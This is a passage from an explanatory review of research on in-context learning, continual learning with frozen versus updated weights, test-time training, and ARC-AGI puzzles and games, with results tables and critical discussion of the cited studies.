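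They conclude that learning from examples is neither recall of the training data nor a symbolic algorithm, meaning one that applies the same steps whatever the symbols are. The claim that it is not recall is well supported, but whether it is a symbolic algorithm depends on whether one counts the model's representation of tokens as part of the algorithm. A model may represent a token poorly if the token was rare in training, and then even a perfect copying procedure would receive poor input. Similarly, Garg's regression network ran something close to least squares on inputs of the usual size but failed on larger ones.

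The saved copies show how both effects changed during training. The largest Pythia model could hardly copy after 512 training steps, but had begun to by step 1,000, starting with common tokens. At that point, the correlation between accuracy and rarity had a strength of about 0.95 across the models. It had weakened to about 0.7 by step 20,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. Translation improved much more gradually, and accuracy on the swapped capitals went up and down.

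Niu and colleagues argue that more training or larger models won't remove the gap between common and rare tokens, because it stopped shrinking and was similar in Pythia models of all sizes. They make the same argument about the gap between easy and hard versions of a task. Their own LLaMA results give reason to doubt this. Adding ten tokens of filler lowered the largest Pythia model's score by 29 points, but lowered the score of the smaller, more recent LLaMA model by only 6. The instruction-tuned version of that LLaMA model fell back to 73.0%, so the details of training seem to matter at least as much as size.

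### Evidence from inside language models

Induction heads explain copying, but they may not be the main source of few-shot performance, which is how well a model does a task after seeing a few examples. Niu and colleagues describe work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who traced this performance mainly to attention heads that construct function vectors. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents the task in the prompt, much like the task vector in the Markov-chain networks. Many of these heads began as induction heads and changed with further training. This suggests that parts that copy patterns early in training later help to represent whole tasks, and that a model can lose induction heads without losing the ability to use examples.

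Niu and colleagues looked for signs of the ability in the largest Pythia model's final activations. They split these activations into 5,120 independent directions and measured how strongly each one supported the correct answer. Support from the strongest direction peaked around step 1,000, when copying first appeared. The number of strongly supportive directions peaked around step 20,000 and then declined. All six tasks followed this pattern even though accuracy on them developed very differently, which suggests that the tasks share some mechanisms. The researchers didn't remove the directions to test whether the model needs them, so the evidence is less direct than that from the addition network.

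### A formal definition of learning

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* puts the question in its title. De Wynter (2025) answers it first with a definition and then with a large experiment on language models. The definition is a version of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner $f$ sees labelled examples from one distribution and then has to label a new set $E$, possibly from another. It has learned the task if

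$$\Pr[\text{error}(f, E) \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error rate that the definition tolerates and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Both must be below one half. In words, the learner must probably be approximately right.

The definition doesn't specify where the learner keeps what it has learned, so a frozen model together with the examples in its prompt can be the learner, and de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning. This shows only that the definition can apply to a model with fixed weights. Whether a particular model satisfies it on a particular task depends on the model's error rate, which researchers have to measure.

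The definition is also stricter than the usual form of PAC learning, in which the examples and the test cases come from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. De Wynter requires the learner to succeed even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples, and much of the later argument depends on this requirement.

### Nine tasks and up to 100 examples

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks from computer science. The prompts contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples. Some gave only examples, while others added a description of the task, a formal specification, instructions the model itself had refined, or a request to work through steps before answering (chain of thought). The main results cover 1.89 million predictions per model.

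Programs generated the data from strings and arbitrary symbols, so that the models had to rely on the examples instead of what they had learned about language. De Wynter also gave 5% of the cases the wrong label, which limits any model that has learned the rule to about 95% accuracy.

For each task, the table gives the best result of any model and the highest average across models for a single type of prompt and number of examples. The averages for Hamiltonian path, stack and reversal leave out models that failed to produce complete results. The last column gives the best result from three conventional methods for the five tasks where de Wynter reports one.

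| Task | Question | Best model | Average | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does "abcabb" occur in the string? | 96% | 94% | 87% |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the route visit every point exactly once? | 93% | 89% | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is the final balance correct? | 94% | 81% | 84% |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 90% | 80% | 95% |
| Maze completion | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 83% | 77% | – |
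| Stack | Do the operations produce the final string? | 92% | 73% | 72% |
| Maze solution | Do the moves lead from start to exit? | 70% | 63% | – |
| Reversal | Is one half the reverse of the other? | 77% | 61% | 72% |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 20% | 16% | – |

Every question except the last has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples, and on seven of the nine tasks the highest average came with 50 or 100 examples. Pan's results suggest that this kind of continued improvement is a sign of task learning.

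However, part of the rise came from models learning how to format their answers rather than how to do the task. When the prompt contained only examples, average accuracy on maze completion was 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. The 9% score is far worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question because de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. When de Wynter separated format errors from wrong labels, the trend became smoother and the models' performance looked better.

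The conventional methods beat the models' average on three of these five tasks, but they trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The best single language model beat the conventional methods on every task except parity.

De Wynter emphasizes the uneven results across related tasks. A finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, can solve both pattern matching and maze solution, yet the models' averages on them differ by 31 points. This is a weak reason to doubt that the models learn, because the tasks a finite automaton can solve vary widely in difficulty. The number of states a task needs is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Parity needs two and finding "abcabb" needs seven, but the models did better at finding the string, probably because attention is well suited to matching short patterns. Parity requires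 a model to take every digit into account, because changing any one of them reverses the answer.

### Where the rule comes from

Several variations help separate what the examples contribute from what the models already know. In one, de Wynter replaced the task description with random words. Accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with meaningful prompts. The description's influence should shrink in this way as examples accumulate, because the description appears only once and each example adds evidence.

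Changing the order of the examples also made little difference. Shen and colleagues had found that LLaMA-7B was sensitive to the order of eight examples, so order may matter less with longer prompts or better models.

Another variation gave GPT-4o only examples with negative labels. Its average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture, although the results varied more. Negative examples alone are a poor way to teach a boundary between two classes, so the model probably got much of the rule from the description or from its training. Taken with the random-word result, this suggests that the models could often use either source alone.

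This ambiguity remains despite the unusual symbols. Parity, reversal and stack operations are standard exercises in computer science, so a model could use the examples to recognise one of them, even if it has never seen these strings. A stricter test would use randomly generated rules, which have no names or textbook descriptions.

De Wynter also ran five of the tasks on a small Qwen 2 model with random weights, which scored zero however many examples it was given. The trained version scored 73.5% on pattern matching with 20 examples. Training is necessary for a model to use examples, but the comparison doesn't show whether training stores the tasks or produces a procedure for learning them.

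### Does failure under shift mean that a model hasn't learned?

To test the stricter requirement, de Wynter built five test sets for each task. The first resembled the examples, and each later set differed from them more. Accuracy tended to fall as the difference grew. The fall was steepest with chain of thought, where the fitted slope was −1.4, compared with −0.4 for prompts with only examples. GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the four models. De Wynter concludes that the models learn the distribution of the examples more than the task, and that in-context learning is real but not robust.

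One objection is that this describes poor learning rather than no learning. De Wynter's own comparison supports the objection, because the conventional methods also got worse on shifted data in every task except parity, and methods such as decision trees are still considered learning algorithms. The counting predictor from the coin example would also fail if the tosses began to alternate. Kirsch's definition only requires a procedure to improve as it receives more examples of a task, and the models did so on most of these tasks. De Wynter's abstract on Microsoft's website calls in-context learning "an effective learning paradigm", though a limited one.

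The test sets also changed the length of the inputs, not just their distribution. The average reversal problem grew from 86 characters to 567, and the average pattern-matching string from 40 to 179. Longer inputs leave more room for mistakes even when a system has the right rule. Reversal had both the largest growth in length and the steepest fall in accuracy, so some of the apparent dependence on the examples' distribution may be difficulty with length.

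Shifted tests are still useful for finding out what a model has learned. A model that had inferred the rule "the number of zeros is even" should not do worse when zeros become more common. If a model's accuracy falls on such strings even though their length is the same, it was probably using a regularity that happened to correlate with the right answer in the examples. Parity comes closest to such a test here, because its strings stayed at about 17 or 18 characters while the pattern of digits changed.

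The four models De Wynter tested date from 2023 and 2024. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and don't let the user control that process. De Wynter expects them to do better but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to shifts. None of the experiments described here tested that prediction. The label experiments used even older models, and the small and large ones behaved differently, so these limits may not apply unchanged to the models of 2026.

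## Whether a model with fixed weights can keep learning

When the prompt ended, de Wynter's models lost whatever they had learned from 100 examples. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability. Someone who explains a topic to a model in one conversation has to explain it again in the next, unless the model has saved notes.

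A longer prompt postpones the loss. But in March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that no model could acquire by imitation the ability to keep learning for months or years with frozen weights, even with a very long prompt. Imitation here includes the next-word prediction used to train language models. Byrnes had earlier doubted that automated search would find good learning algorithms, while the new argument is about what frozen weights can do after the search ends.

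### What a continual learner changes as it runs

Byrnes starts from cases he regards as clear: a DQN agent learning an Atari game, AlphaZero learning board games by playing against itself, and a human brain learning over a lifetime. Each has a procedure for choosing the next action and at least one rule that permanently changes some stored values to improve later actions or predictions.

Systems like these can start from random values and reach expert level, with new learning building on old. They also work out things that nobody has shown them. A DQN agent needs no expert games to copy, and people invented mathematics without a textbook. Byrnes thinks people discussing language models overlook this because they treat continual learning as a problem of losing track of information. He says no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years of work in a field would.

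Byrnes applies the same reasoning to a suggestion by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, that longer contexts might be enough. A group of human geniuses sealed off from the world for 100 years would come out with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, and Byrnes asks whether frozen language models could do the same. He then asks whether a model could understand, criticise and extend an entirely unfamiliar science if its context contained a huge textbook on the subject. His answer is "absolutely not", and if he is right, a group of such models couldn't develop the science either.

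This is his opinion about an experiment, and he doesn't report that anyone has run it. Researchers could run one version by training a model only on old texts, then comparing how well it does with a modern physics textbook in its context to how well it does after further training on the same book.

### What the imitator would have to compute

Byrnes then imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a DQN agent as the agent, starting from random weights, learns to play Atari Breakout over a million iterations. After training, the transformer's weights are fixed, and it plays by making the move it predicts is most likely. Would it keep improving over the next ten million moves, until it played far better than the agent ever did in the training data?

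Byrnes says that an ideal imitator would keep learning. His example is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computable procedure and would need unlimited computing power. The table below is a simplified version of the one he uses to compare it with a transformer.

| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures it can represent | Every computable procedure | One pass through a transformer, for every possible setting of the weights |
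| What it has to imitate | The DQN agent, including its rule for updating weights | The same |
| What it approaches with more data | The DQN agent itself | Whichever trained transformer is closest to the agent |

The DQN agent's moves depend on its weights, which change with every update. To keep improving as the agent would, the transformer has to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes using only its activations. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run those steps with code that changes the weights. A system that does this improves by running the learning algorithm rather than by imitation.

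He applies the same distinction to people. He thinks a language model can imitate a typical person, Joe, as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. It can't imitate the change Joe goes through in that month, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a field that doesn't exist yet. A longer context doesn't help, even one that holds all ten million moves of the Breakout example, because it gives the model a record of what happened but no way to turn that record into new skill.

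Byrnes leaves open whether someone could add a working system for continual learning to a language model, and he doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't reach superintelligence. He also accepts that future models might match what a group of geniuses could do in one minute. People learn little in a minute, and von Oswald and colleagues had shown that frozen networks can reproduce a small number of gradient steps.

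### Could activations do the work of weights?

Several readers objected that the obstacle was the transformer's design and had little to do with imitation. One pointed out that each learning update depends on the one before, while a transformer can perform only about as many steps in sequence as it has layers. A recurrent network has no such limit. If its state held a billion numbers, it could in principle store another network's weights there and update them at every step.

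The number of layers does limit how many steps a model can take, but less strictly than it seems. In Fu's regression experiments, some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. This was possible because linear regression has an exact formula to approximate, which the training of a game-playing network does not. A model can also take more steps by writing. If a model with 100 layers writes 10,000 words one after another, the computation passes through a million layers. Byrnes says that 10,000 passes with written reasoning wouldn't change his argument, but the bottleneck is then what the model can carry forward in the words it has written, rather than the number of layers.

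Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with fixed weights and a huge state could keep learning in principle. But he believes that training would never find such a network, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original learner. He calls this a strong belief but doesn't estimate the compute, so it is the least supported step in his argument. Another reader reported training a small LSTM to imitate a standard hand-written rule for playing slot machines. The training episodes lasted 50 pulls, but the network kept learning until the hundredth pull. A network can therefore acquire a learning rule by imitation when it needs to remember only a few counts. In Kirsch's image experiments, the size of the state determined how much a network could learn, which suggests that larger learners would need a much larger state.

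Researchers have tried this with larger learners. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, they train a transformer on records of reinforcement learning agents as they improve. A reader cited a later paper in this line of work, which included a graph showing the student (the transformer) improving faster than its teacher (the agent it learned from). Byrnes replied that the student had probably seen the teacher's later, better play in training. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point can then beat that monster in two tries without having learned how to learn. The reader agreed that the graph didn't settle the question, though he still thought the paper's results on new tasks might.

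Byrnes proposed a better test, which is to end the training records well before the teacher reaches its best play and see whether the student keeps improving past that point. A student that did so would have acquired some of the teacher's ability to learn. He knew of no paper that reported such a result.

### Reinforcement learning and added code

Language models are now also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, including behavior nobody has demonstrated. One reader argued that longer tasks put more pressure on a model to learn within a single attempt. The bandit player is a small example, because it acquired its way of learning through reinforcement learning, without a teacher to copy.

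Byrnes answered that his argument applies here too. The weights are frozen once they are set, whatever method set them, and the model still has to do with activations what a continual learner does by changing its weights. He also said that searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that researchers generally use it to adjust only a few settings, and that even ambitious searches cover about 100 bits of information. DiscoRL is a counterexample to that figure, because its search set all the weights of a neural network. But it doesn't refute his main claim, because a DiscoRL agent learns through code that changes its weights.

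Another reader thought Byrnes could have used the same argument ten years earlier to claim that a transformer couldn't do eight hours of expert programming, since that work involves learning an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do this work without learning anything new, by recombining what they already knew. He may be right, but his reply makes the claim hard to test, because any success could be recombination unless the task depends on concepts missing from the training data.

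The reply closest to agreement came from a critic who had long argued that learning in context is not enough. He said this view had made his predictions worse, and that he now leaned towards betting on modest additions, such as fine-tuning a model from time to time or training it on the results of its own reasoning. Companies already do something like this. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its Composer model on data from users' sessions as often as every five hours.

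Byrnes doesn't dispute that such a system would be a continual learner, but he attributes its learning to the added code, which collects data and runs gradient descent, rather than to imitation. He also agreed that if people wrote down a family of continual learning algorithms, imitation could in principle find the member that best matched a given learner. By this point the two sides were close on what a system needs. Part of the remaining disagreement, as in the 2020 dispute over the word "learning", was about which component to credit for the learning.

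They still disagreed about how much a language model could do with the added code. Byrnes expects that a closed group of models couldn't invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a reader mentioned a new system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he replied that it relied on Lean, a proof-checking program, whereas human mathematicians had made progress without one. He treated this as a separate question that would be answered in time.

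### The problem of forgetting

If a model has to change its weights to keep learning, the obvious method is to keep training it. The traditional objection is catastrophic interference, where training on a new task destroys a network's ability to do earlier ones. Replaying old examples among the new ones reduces the damage, but storing every old example becomes impractical as tasks multiply.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers overestimated forgetting because they studied small networks. In wider networks, different tasks require changes that overlap less, and networks pretrained on a large dataset forget less than networks trained from scratch. Language models go through several stages of training on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the last. Even when performance on an old task drops, the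 earlier layers often keep the relevant knowledge, and retraining the output layers recovers much of what was lost. A network can also lose its ability to learn new tasks, but standard techniques such as weight decay reduce this.

According to the essay, language models are still bad at building on what they have learned. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve their understanding of the earlier ones. A language model can often learn a new task from its context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later contexts.

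*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes one candidate method, which uses the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a task together with an expert's demonstration, and the student receives only the task. Training moves the student's predictions during its attempt towards those the teacher would make on the same attempt. The model gradually stops needing the demonstration in its context to do the task. Learning from context produces the teacher's predictions, and the training code changes the weights to match them, which is the division of labour that Byrnes described.

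### Writing a document into the weights

Test-time training updates a model's weights as part of ordinary use. Some versions fine-tune a model on the examples of a single puzzle before it answers. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to reading long documents. Its model, TTT-E2E, is a transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens, so it can retain information from earlier text only by storing it in its weights.

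The model reads about 1,000 tokens at a time. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and the program calculates the loss $\ell_t$ on each prediction. The program then takes one step of gradient descent on the average:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $W$ stands for the weights that are allowed to change, $b$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. The model reads the next batch with the new weights. A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. Text the model generates also triggers an update each time it fills a batch. These updates actually change the model's weights, unlike the weight changes that Dherin and colleagues calculated.

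Only one feedforward layer changes in each of the last quarter of the network's blocks. A second feedforward layer in each of those blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in its main training. In a model with 760 million weights, 88 million can change. These return to their starting values $W_0$ before the next document.

Meta-training sets the starting values, $W_0$. For each training document, the program runs through all the updates, adds up the losses at each step and calculates how to change $W_0$ to lower the total. MAML, from Kirsch's comparison, works similarly.

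A case with a single weight $w$ illustrates why the starting point matters. Suppose one kind of document has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, another has the loss $\tfrac{1}{20}(w-1)^2$, and the step size is 1. If the weight never changes, the best compromise is about 0.09. But one update on the first kind of document takes $w$ to 0 wherever it starts, while one update on the second moves it only a tenth of the way to 1. A model that will be updated should therefore start at 1, which is already the best value for the second kind, because a single update will correct it for the first.

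Tandon and colleagues showed the effect in a small transformer without attention, whose only memory of earlier tokens was its weight updates. Updating barely helped when the model started from ordinary weights. But when the starting weights were meta-trained, the loss fell as the model read more tokens, and it performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

### What the updated model remembers

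In the main experiments, the models had 3 billion weights and read books of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than a transformer with full attention at every length. Two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind full attention as the text got longer. At 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention, but training it on short texts took 3.4 times as long.

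TTT-E2E's lead over full attention overstates what the model learns from a document, because most of the lead comes from early tokens and is present before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in the opening of a text, since later updates will prepare the model for the rest. Comparing TTT-E2E with the same design without updates is more informative. At 128,000 tokens, the version without updates was the worst of the designs tested and TTT-E2E was the best. The amount of changeable storage also mattered. The model kept up with full attention on longer texts when updates changed six of its 24 layers, but not when they changed only one or three.

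The results were very different for exact recall. Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in a long, irrelevant text and asked the models to retrieve it. The last row gives the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token window.

| | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Window only, no updates | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
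| TTT-E2E | 100% | 46% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| Share of text in the window | 100% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 6% |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as it would if it could succeed only when the key was still within its attention window. The updates helped it predict the rest of a book but did not measurably improve its recall of an arbitrary string. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which keeps what is useful for prediction and drops details that seem irrelevant.

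TTT-E2E meets Byrnes's requirement that code should change the weights, but it differs greatly from his examples of continual learners. It makes about 128 updates, while a DQN agent makes millions, and it discards what it learned from each book before starting the next. One participant in a related discussion argued that books and similar documents are poor training for continual learning because they rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving.

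### Memories that change at different speeds

Other designs give each layer its own small learning problem. The layer turns every token into a key $k$ and a value $v$, and adjusts its changeable weights $W$ so that the key produces the value. In the simplest version, the loss is $\lVert Wk - v\rVert^2$, and a gradient step of size ½ gives

$$W \leftarrow W + (v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

The layer looks something up by multiplying $W$ by a query. Meta-training sets the fixed weights that produce the keys, values and queries. The table shows three updates when each key has two numbers and each value has one.

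| Pair written | Stored weights | Answer to the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) → 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1) → 5 | (3, 5) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) → 4.8 | (2.4, 4.2) | 2.4 |

Storing the second pair leaves the first intact because their keys don't overlap. The third key overlaps with both, so storing its value damages the earlier answers, a small example of interference.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar construction, according to Tandon and colleagues. The paper compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form new long-term ones. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the weights of the feedforward layers never change after training. The paper describes these as two extreme update rates, infinite for attention and zero for the feedforward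 weights, and proposes adding rates in between.

Their continuum memory system replaces the feedforward layers with blocks that update at different rates. For example, a block that updates every 100 tokens adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has stored, while one that updates every 10,000 tokens keeps its contents longer. Behrouz and colleagues say that knowledge lost from one block can be partly recovered from another. Their complete model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns its own update rule. More of Hope's learning procedure therefore comes from training than in TTT-E2E, where people chose gradient descent.

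On this view, ordinary training is the slowest level of the same process. Behrouz and colleagues call it a form of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set, and they want models without separate phases for training and use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* raises a similar possibility, noting that connections in the brain change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, whereas a language model has a hard boundary between its context and its weights.

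Behrouz and colleagues tested their approach on tasks that included learning a new language, answering questions about a new collection of texts and learning categories that arrive one after another. They call Hope's results promising. Tandon's experiments separately tested the key-value rule, but not Hope. In models with 760 million weights and a context of 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.827 without updates, 2.818 with the key-value rule and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. On average, TTT-E2E gave the correct next token about 2% more probability than the model without updates did. On the pass-key test at 128,000 tokens, the larger model with the key-value rule scored 1%.

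### Notes and retrieval

Knowledge can also be stored outside the model, in files or a database. Claude and ChatGPT already write memories that later conversations can use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that the model itself stays frozen in all these cases. But it suggests that, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, good enough notes, retrieval and context management might suffice for any practical purpose.

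A reader asked Byrnes why an agent that records someone's favourite colour in a database, and can look it up forever, isn't continually learning. Byrnes replied with the story of Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database drawn from 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser scanner. Grog finds a rule about safe energy levels for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before he could use the database. The reader objected that textbooks also explain how ideas connect. In Byrnes's view, Grog would still have to work through those explanations until he understood them, and doing so would change his brain.

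Unlike Grog, language models already understand most of what people have written down. Notes should therefore work well for facts that fit into familiar subjects, such as a user's preferences or the layout of a company's code, and much less well for an entirely new science. Notes in a file can also preserve exact details, such as a pass key, for any length of time, which TTT-E2E does badly.

However, current models don't use notes especially well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests that writing them is harder than it looks, because the model has to identify what it knows that a fresh copy would not, choose what will be useful in all later sessions, and express it in as few words as possible. To do this, it has to distinguish knowledge in its context from knowledge in its weights and predict how another copy will respond to the note. Retrieval can also fail. One user reported that Claude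 learned a book as well as a person would when the whole text was in its context, but did much worse when it could only look passages up. As notes accumulate, they no longer all fit in the context, so the model depends increasingly on finding the right one.

Most tests measure how capable an agent is at one moment, so it is hard to tell how much agents gain from their notes. Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley who works on benchmarks for continual learning, complained in a talk that people discuss how smart agents are and ignore how much they learn. Researchers could adapt Kirsch's measure of learning to test the effect of notes. They would give an agent a series of related tasks and compare its performance on the last task with its performance on the first. They would then repeat the series with an identical agent, erasing its notes after every task. The difference between the two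 agents' improvements would be the contribution of the notes.

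## Puzzles and games designed to measure learning

Asawa's complaint about agents resembles an older one about AI research as a whole. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that researchers kept measuring how well systems perform particular tasks when they should measure how efficiently systems learn new ones. He also proposed a set of puzzles to measure this efficiency, which has since grown into the ARC-AGI series of tests.

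### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Someone who plays chess well must have learned to, so their skill is evidence of a broader ability to learn. The same inference fails for machines. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods its programmers had worked out, and neither the program nor the methods were much use beyond similar board games. Chollet argues that people who call such programs intelligent confuse a process, the programmers' work, with its product, a program that plays chess.

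Even a system trained on data can be highly skilled at a task without being good at handling unfamiliar situations. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores the right action for each situation and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. This is a learning algorithm because it improves as it stores more. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those in the table. In Chollet's terms, developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or by adding data. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

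Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from them. Kirsch's definition of a learning algorithm doesn't include these factors. The two-coin predictor beats the counting predictor on a coin of bias 0.3 only because that bias is built in, so by Chollet's standard its better predictions aren't evidence of better learning.

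### One puzzle from start to finish

Each puzzle in Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one new input grid. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so stored answers to other puzzles don't help. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, so that people and machines start with similar knowledge.

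*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle on a three-by-three grid. Each input row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour that fills the whole row in the output. The table shows how this works, using colours chosen for illustration. Each entry lists the rows from top to bottom.

| | Position of the grey cell | Colour of the row in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | right, middle, left | green, yellow, red |
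| Second example | right, right, right | green, green, green |
| Test | right, left, middle | ? |

The first example fits at least two rules. The colour could depend on where the grey cell is, or the top row could always be green, the middle one yellow and the bottom one red. The second example rules out a fixed colour for each row, because all three rows are green. So the answer is green, red, yellow.

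More than one rule always fits a puzzle's examples. RE-ARC, a collection of programs that generate new versions of ARC puzzles, extends one puzzle to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This rule also fits the puzzle's examples, but Beger and colleagues point out that a solver would have little reason to think of it. A solver needs some sense of which rules are natural, as well as the ability to check rules against the examples.

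*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Most of the knowledge of the puzzles in that program came from the people who wrote the operations.

### Changing the weights for one puzzle

A language model can attempt these puzzles with frozen weights, keeping the rule it infers in its activations or written reasoning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model on each puzzle before it answered.

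The answer to the test is hidden, so the training has to use the example pairs. If a puzzle has three pairs, the program sets one aside, gives the model the other two as examples and trains it to produce the missing output. Doing this for each pair makes three exercises. The program makes more by rotating all the grids or swapping colours throughout. In the grey-cell puzzle, for example, a quarter turn changes the rows into columns but keeps the structure of the rule. After a few rounds of gradient descent on a small set of added weights, the model attempts the real test. The program starts again from the original model for the next puzzle.

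Test-time training raised accuracy to as much as six times that of the same model without the updates. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that test-time training also reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize competition.

In this case, the system's learning changes its weights, so researchers can give the model the same puzzle before and after the updates and attribute the difference to those changes. But the comparison doesn't prove that the updates taught the model a new rule. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on similar puzzles, so the updates may partly have helped it select among operations it had already learned.

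### Games without instructions

A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025 with the same format but with rules that take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

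The score measures how many actions a player needs on its first attempt. For each completed level, it is approximately

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is a typical number for people who completed the level. Taking twice as many actions as a person earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as a person each time, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%.

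Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept the games that at least two of them completed. When ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, it therefore means people collectively. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs within a game, which is closer to Chollet's idea than accuracy is. It doesn't include the experience a model gained in training or the cost of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

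### Six months of scores

A harness is the program that connects a model to a task. It sends the model each new frame, passes the model's chosen action to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model receives with the next request. The model's weights stay fixed during play, so the harness must carry anything the model learns about a game from one move to the next.

The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test models through their developers' interfaces.

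| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Opus 4.6, the best model at release, scored 0.50% in total, according to the paper's April revision. Testing stops once a model has used five times as many actions on a level as a human, so any completed level earns at least about 4%. Opus 4.6 therefore left most of the games unfinished.

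The launch scores aren't strictly comparable with later ones, because ARC Prize changed its prompt to invite models to carry information forward and didn't retest the six models it had already tested. But the new prompt probably explains little of the later rise, since ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of only 1.5% when announcing the change.

More recent entries on ARC Prize's *Results* page include ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both from November 2026. The page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, so these may not have been measured under the same conditions as Astra's 62.7%. On the same page, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

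### The model and its memory

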